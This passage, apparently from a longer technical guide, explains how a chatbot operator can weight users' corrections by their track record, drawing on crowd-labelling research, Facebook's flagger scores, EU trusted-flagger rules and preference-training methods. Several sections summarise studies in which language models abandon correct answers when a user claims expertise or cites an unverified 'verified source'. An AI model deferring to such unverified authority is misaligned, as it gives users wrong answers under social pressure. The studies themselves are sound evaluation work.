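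Because most corrections are wrong, even a fairly accurate checker can confirm many wrong ones. *Towards Trustworthy AutoGrading of Short, Multi-lingual, Multi-type Answers* (2022) describes a model that marked short exam answers right or wrong with about 86.5 percent accuracy. If a checker were that accurate on both right and wrong corrections, and 15 percent of corrections were right, 47 percent of those it confirmed would be wrong. Current models are better graders, but the same arithmetic applies at any level of accuracy. The paper proposes sending difficult answers to a human, which allowed the model to grade the rest with close to human accuracy.

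An operator can adjust for the checker's mistakes by having staff recheck a random sample of its verdicts. Suppose this shows that the checker confirms 90 percent of right corrections and 10 percent of wrong ones. A user who is never right will then appear to be right 10 percent of the time, and one who is right 60 percent of the time will appear to be right 58 percent of the time. If m is the share of a user's corrections that the checker confirmed, the adjusted share is

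(m − 0.1)/0.8

The adjustment assumes that the checker makes mistakes equally often for every user. That assumption fails if the checker is closely related to the assistant and misses the same errors. Users who notice those errors would get low scores for their most valuable corrections. Don-Yehiya and her co-authors saw signs of this problem when their judging model often failed to recognise an improved answer. Checking corrections against outside sources is therefore safer than relying on a similar model's judgment.

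In the latest Euclid lens search, neural networks scored 68 million objects, volunteers made over 4.5 million classifications of the 300,000 most promising, and researchers inspected about 30,000. Objects that the networks scored very highly could go straight to the researchers, so a mistake by the volunteers couldn't remove them. Holloway and colleagues estimate that the search found 73 percent of the definite lenses in the area, but only 34 percent of the definite and probable lenses combined. An operator could likewise let a model settle simple corrections, ask users with good records about harder ones, and leave the rest to staff, while sending anything that could cause serious harm straight to staff.

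Staff verdicts can also be wrong. In a related project, 769 volunteers graded possible lenses as definite, probable, possible or not lenses. *Refining the strong lens sample with Space Warps crowd-sourced science* (Holloway, Verma and colleagues, 2026) scored the volunteers against the researchers' average grade. The researchers often disagreed with one another, and for objects that were not lenses, one researcher's grade was worth only about 1.9 volunteers' grades. The paper also scored each researcher against the average, leaving out that researcher's own grade so that it wouldn't inflate their agreement. An operator with several reviewers should likewise exclude a reviewer's own verdicts when scoring that reviewer, and should not count claims on which reviewers disagree in users' records.

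### Facebook's scores for people who flag news

Facebook used checked reports to score users on a much larger scale. In August 2018, Tessa Lyons, its product manager for fighting misinformation, told *The Washington Post* that the company had spent the past year developing a score between zero and one for its users. According to CJR's *Facebook has a trustworthiness score for you, but it's top secret* (2018), Lyons said people often report a story as false because they disagree with its premise or want to hurt a particular publisher.

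AFP's *Facebook flags users who try to 'game' fact-checking effort* (2018) reports that Facebook called the newspaper's account "just plain wrong" and said it had no unified score for how trustworthy a person was. Facebook said it did have a process to protect against people who flag news indiscriminately, based partly on how often a user reported stories as false that fact-checkers had verified. Repeatedly reporting accurate stories as false pushed a user's score towards zero. Facebook used the score as one of many signals to decide which flagged posts to send to fact-checkers first.

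The two accounts agree that a score existed but disagree about what it measured. Facebook described it as a track record for only one kind of report. The company had good reason to insist on the difference, because how reliably someone flags false news is weak evidence of whether their own posts are honest.

Outsiders couldn't tell whether the company kept to that narrow use. *Facebook Is Rating How Trustworthy You Are* (Morris, 2018) notes that Lyons did not explain the criteria, which worried some privacy experts. An academic writing in The Conversation believed that the score also affected how widely a user's posts spread. The academic argued that users should see their own scores privately, because a secret score might discourage people from flagging anything and a public one would shame those who flagged wrongly. Private scores seem the right balance for corrections too, though telling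 users exactly which corrections count helps them build a record from easy ones.

### Trusted and suspended reporters in EU law

The European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, requires platforms that publish users' material to treat some people who report illegal content differently from others. It doesn't tell a chatbot operator how to handle a disputed deadline, but it is a worked-out set of rules for the same problem.

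Article 22 requires platforms to process notices from "trusted flaggers" first and without undue delay. A national regulator grants this status to organisations that have relevant expertise, are independent of the platforms, and report carefully and accurately. If a trusted flagger sends many inaccurate notices, the platform passes the evidence to the regulator, which can investigate and withdraw the status.

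Article 23 requires platforms to warn anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded notices, and then to stop processing that person's notices for a reasonable period. Platforms must decide case by case, considering the number of unfounded notices, their share of all the notices the person sent, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, the person's intentions. Looking at both the number and the share protects someone whose only report was wrong, much as shrinkage does. Platforms must also explain their policy in their terms and conditions.

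Trusted flaggers get a faster decision, but the law doesn't require platforms to presume that they are right. Duolingo and Facebook say they also used scores to decide what reviewers saw first. A user's record doesn't settle what is true in any of these cases.

### Selective checking and random audits

If an operator uses reliability scores to choose which corrections to check, and only those checks change the scores, a low score can become permanent. Suppose the operator checks corrections only from users whose estimated reliability is at least 0.14. A new user starts at 0.15, or 3/20. One wrong correction lowers the estimate to 3/21, or 0.143, and a second lowers it to 3/22, or 0.136. The operator then stops checking this user's corrections, so the score can't recover.

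A good user who is right 60 percent of the time has a 16 percent chance of getting their first two corrections wrong and permanently losing their influence. Users who were careless at first and later improved would also be stuck without influence. The reverse mistake corrects itself, because a bad user who starts with two lucky corrections stays above the threshold and keeps getting checked.

Facebook's system could have produced this feedback loop, because users' scores helped decide which posts fact-checkers saw, and the fact-checkers' verdicts affected the scores. Duolingo's model learned from reports that reviewers had handled, and its own ranking influenced which reports they handled. If the model gave low scores to reports of a valid regional spelling, reviewers would rarely see them and the model would rarely learn that the spelling was acceptable.

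Selective checking also distorts what the operator believes about users in general. Suppose 10,000 corrections arrive in a week, 1,000 from highly rated users who are right half the time and 9,000 from everyone else, who are right 10 percent of the time. If staff check only the corrections from highly rated users, they will conclude that half of all corrections are right, when the true share is 14 percent. They will also miss 900 of the 1,400 valid corrections, because lower-rated users submit so many more corrections overall.

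The remedy is to check a random sample of corrections regardless of their authors' scores. Suppose staff check all 1,000 corrections from highly rated users and a random 5 percent of the 9,000 others, and find that about 500 of the first group and 45 of the second are right. Each checked correction from the larger group represents 20 corrections, so the operator should count it 20 times. The estimated share of right corrections is then (500 + 45 × 20)/10,000, or 14 percent, whereas counting all 1,450 checked corrections equally would give 38 percent. In general, each checked correction should count in inverse proportion to its chance of being checked.

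When an operator checks only the corrections that look most convincing, users will seem more reliable than they are. Random audits don't have this bias, so the operator should record why each correction was checked. Hidden tests also avoid it. Space Warps, for example, shows test images to volunteers with low scores as often as to others with the same amount of practice.

Random audits fix the averages quickly but do little for an individual who seldom writes. With a 5 percent audit, someone who sends one correction a month waits 20 months on average for the next check. The operator can help these users by aiming more audits at people with few verdicts and by ranking users for checking by the upper end of the plausible range for their reliability. Two standard deviations above the estimate is about 0.28 for a user with 0 right corrections out of 2, and about 0.18 for a user with 3 right out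 of 40. The first user should therefore get the next check, even though neither of their corrections was right.

Older verdicts can also count for less. If every verdict loses half its weight each year while the imaginary corrections keep theirs, the estimate for the user with two wrong corrections returns to 0.143 after a year, and the user qualifies for checking again. A user with 40 wrong corrections out of 40 would need about five years to reach that estimate.

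## Claimed and inferred expertise

Most users have no checked corrections. The operator can start them all at the population average, which was 0.15 in the earlier examples, or look for evidence of expertise. A user may mention a profession, hold a credential that the operator has verified, or write a message that shows knowledge of the subject. Each of these can raise the user's starting estimate in the relevant subject. The size of the increase depends largely on how easily someone without the expertise could send the same signal.

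### A stated profession

Suppose 10 percent of corrections to visa answers come from immigration advisers, who are right 60 percent of the time, and the rest come from people who are right 10 percent of the time. The average is 0.15, as before. One user adds "I'm an immigration adviser". If a fifth of real advisers mention their job when they correct an answer, the value of the statement depends on how many other users say the same:

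| Other users who say they are advisers | Chance that this user is one | Chance that the correction is right | Correction multiplies the odds of an error by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.60 | 28.5 |
| 1% | 69% | 0.44 | 15 |
| 5% | 31% | 0.25 | 6.5 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.15 | 3.4 |

The last column still assumes that 5 percent of the assistant's answers are wrong. In the bottom row, non-advisers say they are advisers as often as real advisers do, so the statement carries no information and the correction gets a newcomer's weight. The table treats impostors as being as accurate as other non-advisers, but someone who invents a job to win an argument is probably less accurate.

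Instead of guessing these rates, the operator can have staff check a random sample of visa corrections that mention a relevant job. The share that proves right already accounts for impostors. Staff would have to repeat the check from time to time, because a false job title is easy to type and more people will use one if it works.

After a few corrections have been checked, the results matter more than the user's statement. For a user in the 5 percent row, three right corrections raise the estimate from 0.25 to 0.59, and three wrong ones lower it to 0.12. The statement should affect the estimate only for visa claims. If the same user corrects an answer about tax, the estimate starts at the average for tax.

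### A verified credential

An operator can verify a user's expertise by checking a professional register or accepting a login issued by a hospital or law firm. Faking this verification means borrowing or stealing an account, so the top row of the table nearly applies. In the shrinkage formula, a verified adviser starts with 12 of 20 imaginary visa corrections counted as right, instead of 3.

Twenty imaginary corrections may be too many. An adviser who gets 4 out of 20 checked corrections right would still have an estimate of 0.40, while an ordinary user with the same record would have 0.18. If advisers vary a lot in reliability, the operator can start them with 3 right out of 5 imaginary corrections instead, which has the same average but gives this adviser an estimate of 0.28.

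A licence shows that its holder once met a standard, but not whether they have heard about last month's fee change or how readily they object to an answer. A credential is therefore a reason to raise the estimate of how well a user can tell right answers from wrong ones, but the operator still has to learn from the user's own record how readily they object.

### Knowledge shown in the message

A user who writes that a fee rose to £45 in April and points to the second table of the official notice gives better evidence than one who only types "that's wrong". This is mainly because anyone can open the notice and see whether the reference is made up.

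Sounding like an expert is much weaker evidence of expertise. Technical vocabulary and a confident tone used to take some study to imitate, but any chatbot can now supply them in seconds. They also reflect a person's schooling and first language, not just their knowledge of visas.

An operator can train a model on checked corrections to predict which ones are right, as Duolingo did with the wording of learners' reports. The model could use whether a correction names a source, gives a replacement answer or explains the mistake. These features describe the message more than its author, since the same person may cite a document in one correction and guess in the next.

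The signals overlap. Advisers are more likely than other people to cite the notice, so an operator who multiplies the factor for a job title by the factor for a citation counts some of the same evidence twice. A safer method is to measure how often corrections with both signals are right.

### Users who call themselves experts

Assistants already receive statements like these in conversation, and they either change their answers or don't, without anyone calculating a weight.

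In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven small models multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects, adding a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe. The models agreed with the wrong answer 63.7 percent of the time on average. The researchers then had the user introduce themselves as a beginner, an intermediate or an expert, with a sentence describing their ability.

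The paper reports that the level of expertise changed agreement by at most 4.4 points in any model, but its detailed results show larger spreads for two models, 4.5 points for Qwen2.5 and 7.2 for Pythia. The models showed no general tendency to defer to experts, and six of the seven agreed slightly less with the expert than with the beginner. In Llama 3.1, the three levels produced almost the same internal state, which suggests that the model barely distinguished them.

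A much larger study reached the same result. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, asked 14 models 42,000 factual questions that each had a single short answer. They added a right or wrong user opinion in 21 wordings. Whether users claimed expertise in the area, expertise in something else or no expertise changed accuracy by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

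Other changes in wording mattered more, including how sure the user sounded. The strongest effect came from "we think the answer is X", which presents the opinion as one the model shares. When that opinion was wrong, accuracy was 0.29 lower than with no opinion, at 0.28. Seo and colleagues note that the models may have treated this prompt as a scene to continue, so it may not measure deference.

Ignoring an unverified "I'm an expert" is close to the right response if impostors are common. But the models in Wang and colleagues' test weren't being sceptical. They agreed with the wrong answer 63 percent of the time when it came from a self-described beginner and 62 percent when it came from an expert, giving both far too much weight. Seo and colleagues found that larger models abandoned right answers less often but were no better at dropping a wrong answer when the user suggested a different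 wrong one.

### Experts quoted by the user

The results change when the prompt attributes the opinion to somebody else. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, tested three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on questions from US medical licensing exams. They followed each question with a hint that a person with a certain title "thinks the answer is B", where B was wrong. With no hint, the models were right roughly 60 percent of the time. When the hint was attributed to a board-certified physician, accuracy was 15 percent for Llama 3.1, 29 percent for Qwen3 and 34 percent for Gemma 2. The same hint attributed to a first-year medical student had little effect.

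Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help. In one case, Gemma worked out the correct urine values for a diabetic patient and then chose the physician's option, which contradicted those values.

Joswin and colleagues offer three reasons why Wang and colleagues saw no such effect. The earlier study described levels of skill instead of using titles that society recognises, matched the user's field to the question at random, and had users describe their own expertise. The second reason is uncertain, because Wang and colleagues don't make clear whether the fields matched. Their own data support the third. When they put the opinion in the third person, with wordings such as "a researcher in quantum computing", agreement fell by 13.6 points on average, but in the four models trained to follow instructions, it was now 6 to 11 points higher for an expert than for a beginner.

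An earlier paper from an overlapping team, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam's *Who Endorsed It?* (2026), found a similar hierarchy in several subjects. Expert endorsements raised accuracy when they were correct, but made the models more confident in the wrong answer when they were not. Models trained to reason at length were about as susceptible as the others.

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, compared the two kinds of statement directly. They asked eight models trivia questions and added the same wrong answer in one of two ways. One version began "According to the verified source", and in the other the user wrote "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure". The table gives the change in the share of wrong answers, in percentage points, for five of the models:

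| Model | "Verified source" | User as "domain expert" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +34.5 | −3.1 |
| Grok-4.20 | +79.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +79.3 | +20.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | +78.1 | +15.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |

The two effects were closer in size in the other three models, all of which have downloadable weights. Gemini barely responded to either, so the weakness isn't inevitable, although the scoring program could read only about 77 percent of its answers.

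In three models, Kumar and Chopra also removed a pattern of internal activity associated with following the source, which cut agreement with the wrong source by 64 to 78 points. Removing the pattern associated with following the user cut agreement with the wrong source by at most 11 points. Training a model to stand up to users may therefore leave it just as ready to follow a source that a user quotes.

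Many models seem to have learned to discount "I'm a physician and it's B" but not "A physician says it's B". The second statement is, if anything, weaker evidence, because it adds the chance that the user misheard. This is bad for an operator, because any user can type a phrase like "verified source" into a prompt without anyone having verified the source.

### Giving way when unsure

Some of this deference may be reasonable. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models give way more often on questions they are unsure about. To gauge uncertainty, they put each question to a model 50 or 100 times and measured how much its answers varied. They then had the model choose among four options, proposed a fifth that was always wrong, and asked it to choose again. The seven models were GPT-5.4 and six open models of 24 to 70 billion parameters.

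On economics questions, models that had given the same answer every time switched in 10.1 percent of cases on average, compared with 37.6 percent for models whose answers had varied. For medical diagnosis the figures were 29.0 and 39.6 percent. Guo and colleagues call switching away from a consistent answer pure sycophancy. That seems too strong, because a model can be consistently wrong, and then it ought to be open to correction.

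They also varied who proposed the new option. The neutral prompt asked the model to consider an alternative, the assertive prompt used the words "I believe the correct answer is" before the new option, and the authoritative prompt attributed the suggestion to the attending physician or a panel of senior economists. Models generally switched least with the neutral prompt and most with the authoritative one. In Mistral and Qwen, the extra switching appeared even when their answers had never varied. In GPT-5.4, authority changed only how steeply switching rose with uncertainty, and that effect is easier to defend.

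Under Bayes' rule, an assistant should defer more to a correction when it is less sure of its own answer. A correction from a verified adviser raises the odds that the assistant is wrong by a factor of 28.5. The probability of an error rises from 0.05 to 0.60 if the answer had a 95 percent chance of being right, and from 0.40 to 0.95 if it had a 60 percent chance.

The new option was always wrong, so the experiment can show only the harm of listening to experts, and a model that ignored every physician would have scored perfectly. Seo and colleagues also tested correct opinions. On average, the models adopted them for 53 percent of the questions they had first answered incorrectly, and a model that ignored users would not have made these improvements.

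### When a title adds to the argument

If a user gives a reason, the operator can judge the reason as well as the person. The title is then worth only what it adds once the message is known. It multiplies the odds of an error by

P(title | answer wrong, message) / P(title | answer right, message)

Suppose the message links to the official notice and a staff member opens it. The notice establishes the fee, whoever sent the link. Given what the notice contains, an adviser and a student are equally likely to have sent the message, so the ratio is 1 and the sender's title adds no information about the fee.

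A job title still helps when the evidence isn't public. For example, an adviser may have seen the visa office reject three applications this week because they included the old fee. No document records this yet, so the operator has only the person's word, and it matters whether they are really an adviser.

Knowing the author's expertise also helps when an argument may have left something out. An adviser and a student can quote the same paragraph of the rules, but the adviser is more likely to know whether a later paragraph overrides it. The adviser's quotation is therefore better evidence until somebody reads the rest of the document. If readers can't follow an argument at all, as with some medical or mathematical points, they have to judge it mostly by what they know about the author.

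All of this assumes that the user's title is real. A model usually can't tell, so it should treat the title as one of the weaker kinds of evidence in the first table and look for a claim in the message that it can check. It can search for the notice or ask the user where they saw the new fee. A user with first-hand knowledge can usually answer, and the answer is stronger evidence than the title.

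### Knowing which sources are reliable

A model that could verify its sources would still have to weight them properly. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models do this, using 132 news websites whose reliability other researchers had already rated. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that one of the websites gave a certain figure and asked again. The figure was the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three.

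The models hardly distinguished between reliable and unreliable websites. In every model, the correlation between a site's reliability and how far the model moved its answer was between 0.02 and 0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Popularity had slightly more influence than reliability. Larger and newer models were generally better at moving towards the truth and at keeping right answers (GPT-5 kept 92 percent of them), but not at favouring reliable sites.

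Lack of knowledge explains only part of this. The researchers asked the models to rate each website and to move further for reliable ones. The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the independent ratings. How far the models moved correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, so they followed even their own judgments only loosely.

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether models might fail to favour reliable sites because they have only the user's word for what a site said, and so sensibly discount every such report. They told two small models, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini, that they had searched the web and verified what the site said. The models still did not favour reliable sites, which counts against that explanation, at least for those two.

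The researchers also surveyed 299 American chatbot users. About 96 percent of those who saw the final wording agreed that a chatbot should adjust more in response to a more reliable source, and 84 percent of the full sample agreed that it should keep a correct answer when a source contradicts it. Most said they would trust a chatbot less if it broke these rules. The rules are hard to disagree with, though, and a chatbot can't follow the second rule directly because it doesn't know in advance which of its answers are correct. The survey was also about websites, and people may feel differently about a chatbot that rates their own reliability.

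An operator should therefore calculate weights outside the conversation and use them to decide which corrections staff check first. Passing the weights to the model as a note is risky, because Kumar and Chopra's results suggest that a label such as "verified expert" could make many models defer to the user far more often than a factor of 28.5 justifies. If the operator does tell the model who the user is, it should measure how much more often the model then changes right answers, as well as wrong ones.

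Guo and colleagues suggest setting openness to correction by product, so that an assistant for physicians is open to expert correction and one for patients holds its position more firmly. That is sensible if the operator controls who can log in, since the login then works as a verified credential. But the difference should apply only to subjects in which physicians know more. If a patient says the tablets they were given are white, not blue, the assistant should believe them.

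## Measured accuracy gains in labelling and in model training

The gain from weighting users depends on how much they differ in accuracy and how many judgments each has made. Most of the evidence comes from paid data-labelling projects, where weighting has corrected between almost none and about 10% of the labels.

### Six labelling projects

In November 2026, Wullschleger and colleagues, whose item response models were described earlier, compared methods for combining labels on six datasets. Several people had labelled each item, and experts had separately confirmed the right answers. Each method used only the labels, and the researchers compared its answers with the experts'. They tested majority voting, Dawid–Skene, GLAD, MACE, six item response models and WAWA, which weights people by how often they agree with the current consensus. Three of the item response models also estimate which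 wrong answers each person tends to give.

The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which here are close to the percentage of right answers. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the labellers' accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Labels per item | Labels per person | Spread | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music genres | 4 | 67 | 24 | 69.4 | 77.1 | 79.8 (MACE) |
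| Film reviews | 6 | 137 | 17 | 88.9 | 91.5 | 91.8 (item response) |
| Look-alike animals | 5 | 2,603 | 15 | 81.2 | 84.3 | 84.6 (item response) |
| Sentence pairs | 10 | 34 | 12 | 91.7 | 92.9 | 93.1 (item response) |
| CIFAR-10N photographs | 3 | 201 | 6 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 91.5 (item response) |
| CIFAR-10H photographs | 51 | 200 | 6 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.3 (Dawid–Skene) |

The gain over majority voting roughly follows how much labellers vary in accuracy. It is ten points for music, where some labellers were excellent and others very inaccurate, and almost nothing for the two sets of photographs, where nearly all were about equally good. The music labellers were right 73 percent of the time on average, more often than their majority vote, probably because some of those who labelled the most tracks were among the least accurate. An operator who counts every correction equally risks the same loss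 of accuracy if the users who object constantly are unreliable.

The choice between weighted methods matters much less. On every dataset, the best method beat the best one of a different type by less than half a point. The ranking varies between datasets because the methods need different amounts of data. With ten music genres, a Dawid–Skene confusion matrix has 90 free parameters per person, but the average person supplied only 67 labels, so simpler methods did better. The animal dataset has 15 species and therefore 210 parameters per person, but each person supplied about 2,600 labels, which was enough for modelling each person's confusions between species to improve accuracy.

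Weighted methods can also do worse than majority voting. Dawid–Skene did slightly worse on CIFAR-10N, and majority voting beat the weighted methods on a toxicity dataset discussed in the next section.

Weighting can improve the probabilities attached to answers even when it changes few of the answers themselves. On CIFAR-10N, GLAD's answers were no more accurate than the majority's, but its Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better) was 0.131, compared with 0.164 for the plain share of votes. Better probabilities would help an operator who uses them to decide which claims staff check first.

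Wullschleger and colleagues also replaced the labels from up to half of the animal labellers with random labels. Dawid–Skene did better than the item response models when there were few random labellers, and worse when there were many. The advantage of both over majority voting grew with the number of random labellers.

### Why a points system barely helped

Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, tested a simple reputation score that a working system for sorting shop products had used. Each labeller's weight starts at 1, rises by 0.1 whenever they agree with the weighted consensus on an item, and falls by 0.1 whenever they disagree, but always stays between 0 and 2.

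The working system's data are confidential, so Beskorovainyi simulated 12 labellers and 1,500 yes/no items. Five labellers were experts, right 85 to 97 percent of the time, five were mediocre (58 to 72 percent) and two were worse than chance (35 to 50 percent). The table shows the percentage of items that each method labelled correctly, averaged over 60 runs.

| Votes per item | Majority vote | Points system | Dawid–Skene |
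|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81.2 | 81.2 | 88.2 |
| 5 | 87.3 | 88.1 | 94.4 |
| 7 | 91.0 | 93.2 | 97.0 |

The points system barely helped because of its cap. Anyone who agrees with the consensus more often than not gains points faster than they lose them, so their weight rises to the cap of 2 whether they are right 60 percent of the time or 95. The median final weight was 2.0 for both experts and mediocre labellers. By the log-odds rule, someone who is right 91 percent of the time should count almost four times as much as someone who is right 65 percent of the time. With three votes per item, even the two bad labellers ended with a median weight of 1.9, probably because each vote made up a third of the consensus it was scored against.

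Beskorovainyi says Dawid–Skene leads because it estimates a full error profile for each person instead of one number. That can't be the main reason here, because each simulated labeller was equally accurate on both kinds of item, so one number described them completely. The points system does worse because it calculates the wrong number. Beskorovainyi also recommends using, at a minimum, a log-odds weight that doesn't give many people the same capped value, and that advice fits the evidence better.

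A full profile does matter when people make one kind of mistake more than the other. When Beskorovainyi made the labellers miss positive items more often than they raised false alarms, Dawid–Skene's lead over majority voting grew to 8.7–10.8 points. Replacing the two bad labellers with mediocre ones shrank the lead to 3.0–3.5 points, and the points system did no better than majority voting. All these figures slightly favour Dawid–Skene because the simulated labellers make independent errors, as the model assumes.

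A points system would fail in the opposite direction if users gained a point for each confirmed correction and lost one for each rejected correction. Most corrections are wrong, so nearly everyone's score would fall to zero, including that of a user whose corrections are right 45 percent of the time. But if 5 percent of the assistant's answers are wrong, a correction from that user multiplies the odds that the answer is wrong by about 15.

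### Small samples and uneven judges

Each labeller in that simulation judged at least 375 items on average. In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) tested far fewer items per judge, using five AI models to rate news summaries, chatbot replies and translations. Ahn then measured how closely each method's combined scores matched human raters' ranking of the items, on a scale where 1 means the same order.

On all 1,600 summaries, Dawid–Skene scored 0.555 and a plain average of the five ratings scored 0.521. On random samples of 50 summaries, the gap shrank to 0.529 versus 0.526. On samples of 50 translations, Dawid–Skene did slightly worse than the plain average. Each judge's confusion matrix has 25 cells on a five-point scale. In the samples of 50 summaries, 86 percent of the cells had fewer than five observations, compared with 25 percent in the full set.

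Ahn's own method, AGORA, needs only five numbers per judge. It gives each item a hidden quality θᵢ, and gives each judge a sensitivity αⱼ and four cut-offs βⱼₖ:

probability that judge j gives item i a rating of at least k = σ(αⱼθᵢ − βⱼₖ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A judge with a sensitivity near zero gives the same mix of ratings to good and bad items, so the method assigns that judge almost no weight. A judge's weight grows roughly with the square of their sensitivity, and the cut-offs adjust for strict or lenient judges. The method also shrinks the sensitivity of uninformative judges towards zero. On samples of 50 summaries, it scored 0.550.

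That result came from five judges of very different quality. Ahn also drew 30 random panels of five from 14 models and tested them on 50 items. AGORA beat Dawid–Skene on most panels, but its mean lead over simple averaging was only 0.008 for summaries, 0.003 for chatbot replies and zero for translations. Dawid–Skene did worse than simple averaging on all three.

The advantage is larger when some judges rate summaries at random. As Ahn added up to eight such judges, the plain average fell from 0.536 to 0.436, while AGORA stayed between 0.543 and 0.562. So weighting did little for a panel of reasonable judges and mostly protected the result from bad ones.

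An operator can estimate in advance whether weights will help. Ahn calculates each judge's average agreement with the others, then measures how much these averages vary from judge to judge. This variation can be measured without an answer key, and it correlated at 0.73 with AGORA's gain over the plain average on summaries and at 0.61 on chatbot replies. It would be misleading if several judges agreed because they shared a mistake.

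Older comparisons had similar results. According to Ahn, Zheng and colleagues showed in 2017 that these models need many labels per item to estimate reliability stably, and Paun and colleagues showed in 2018 that they perform equally well when labellers are about equally reliable.

### From better labels to better models

Much of the gain in label accuracy disappears when developers train a model on the combined labels. Beskorovainyi trained classifiers on made-up product names with simulated labels. Dawid–Skene labels were six to seven points more accurate than majority-vote labels, but they improved the better classifier by only 1.2 to 1.8 points and a simpler one by less than a point.

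Wullschleger and colleagues found the same with real labels. A music classifier trained on Dawid–Skene labels scored 67.7, compared with 63.5 for one trained on majority labels, although the labels themselves differed by almost eight points. On CIFAR-10N, the classifier trained on Dawid–Skene labels was slightly worse than the one trained on majority labels. On CIFAR-10H, they improved the classifier without weighting annotators, by training on the share of people who chose each answer instead of on the winning answer. The score rose from 88.5 to 90.9, presumably because photographs that people label differently are ambiguous.

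Companies also train chatbots on people's preferences. A labeller picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the preferred one. These judgments are less consistent than labels on photographs. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared the preferences in Anthropic-HH, a widely used public dataset, with the scores of eight reward models. None of the models agreed with the human choice for 7 percent of the pairs, and only one to three agreed for another 19 percent.

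The reward models could also be wrong, so Yeh and colleagues had three people judge 160 of the pairs again. Where these judges and all the reward models rejected the original choice, 64 percent of the problems were labelling mistakes. Where the three judges disagreed with one another, mistakes explained only 2 percent of the cases. In 94 percent, the question was a matter of taste, the judges wanted different things from an answer, or some judges were stricter than others. A reliability score for preferences therefore partly measures how common someone's tastes are. This is less of a problem for factual corrections, such as one about a deadline.

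### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, ICML 2026) applies Dawid–Skene to preference data. Existing training methods usually treat a 3–2 vote between two answers the same as a 5–0 vote. The paper's method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization, changes both which answer counts as preferred and how strongly each pair affects training.

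The method first converts each person's judgment into a vote for answer A, answer B or a tie. The EM algorithm then estimates a three-by-three confusion matrix for each person and the probability that each preference is the true one. The method keeps the most probable preference and drops the pair if that preference is a tie. On the MultiPref dataset, the method raised the share of ties from 12 to 29 percent.

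Each person's reliability score q is the average of their three probabilities of voting correctly. For each pair, the method takes the people who voted for A or B and calculates P, the share of their total reliability that belongs to A's supporters. It then measures how one-sided the vote was:

s = 1 + P log₂P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

training weight = ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1)

An even split gives s = 0 and a unanimous vote gives s = 1. The constant λ controls how sharply the weight rises, and tanh levels off at 1. With λ = 1 and five equally reliable people, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote gets 0.51, so unanimous pairs count about 1.7 times as much as 3–2 pairs. A tie still gets half of the maximum weight.

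Reliability has little effect at this last step. Two people with scores of 0.8 who prefer A contribute 1.6 in total, and three with scores of 0.5 who prefer B contribute 1.5, so the method treats this as an almost even split. Most scores on MultiPref lay between 0.5 and 0.8, so reliability must have its main effect in the earlier step, when the EM algorithm chooses the preferred answer.

An experiment that removed parts of the method confirms this. Huang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MultiPref's 10,461 pairs. The table gives the length-adjusted percentage of prompts on which the trained model's answer beat an older GPT-4 model's.

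| Training data | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Equal counting | 35.6 |
| Equal counting, with pairs weighted by agreement | 35.8 |
| Dawid–Skene labels, with every pair weighted equally | 37.5 |
| Both | 38.3 |

Part of the improvement could come simply from dropping doubtful pairs. To test this, the researchers removed the pairs that labellers had said they were least confident about. This gave a win rate of 36.1, so it probably explains only some of the gain.

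Huang and colleagues repeated the full comparison with two base models, two datasets and three training methods. The length-adjusted win rate rose in all 12 combinations, by between 0.1 and 11.7 points. The largest gains came with the SimPO training method on the HelpSteer2 dataset, where ordinary training had made the models worse, so the new method mostly reduced that harm. With the other two training methods, gains were at most about three points. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, performance fell slightly in two of the 12 combinations.

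The HelpSteer2 results provide little evidence about weighting people, because the dataset doesn't record who gave which rating. The researchers treated the first rating of every pair as one person's, the second as another's, and so on. They argue that the positions differ in consistent ways, which may be true, but the ratings in one position may come from many people, so they don't show how reliable any one person is.

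MultiPref identifies its 227 labellers, and a few of them got very low reliability scores. Huang and colleagues found that these people had mostly labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate, so they may have been good labellers. Shrinking the scores towards the average would have fixed this. An operator who copied the method without shrinkage would give most users almost arbitrary scores.

### Running scores for an AI agent's advisers

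AI agents face a version of the operator's problem when other models give them conflicting advice. *BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) gave an agent a running estimate of how reliable each of its six advisers was. The system updates each estimate based on whether that adviser's answers turn out to be right, rather than on whether the advisers agree.

The system predicts whether an answer is right from who gave it, the kind of question and the answer's content. An adviser can therefore have a high score on science questions and a low one on code. If μ is the prediction on a scale where wrong answers count as −1 and right ones as +1, and v is its uncertainty, then

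probability that the answer is right = Φ(μ/√(1 + v))

With no checked answers, μ is 0 and the probability is one half. When v is large, the probability stays close to one half, which is a form of shrinkage. The agent then attends less to the words of less reliable advisers.

It also decides whether to listen to anyone. Let κ be the agent's estimated chance of being right on its own, T the reliability of its best adviser's answer, ρ its accuracy when it has good advice and δ the accuracy it loses by following bad advice. Its expected accuracy after consulting is

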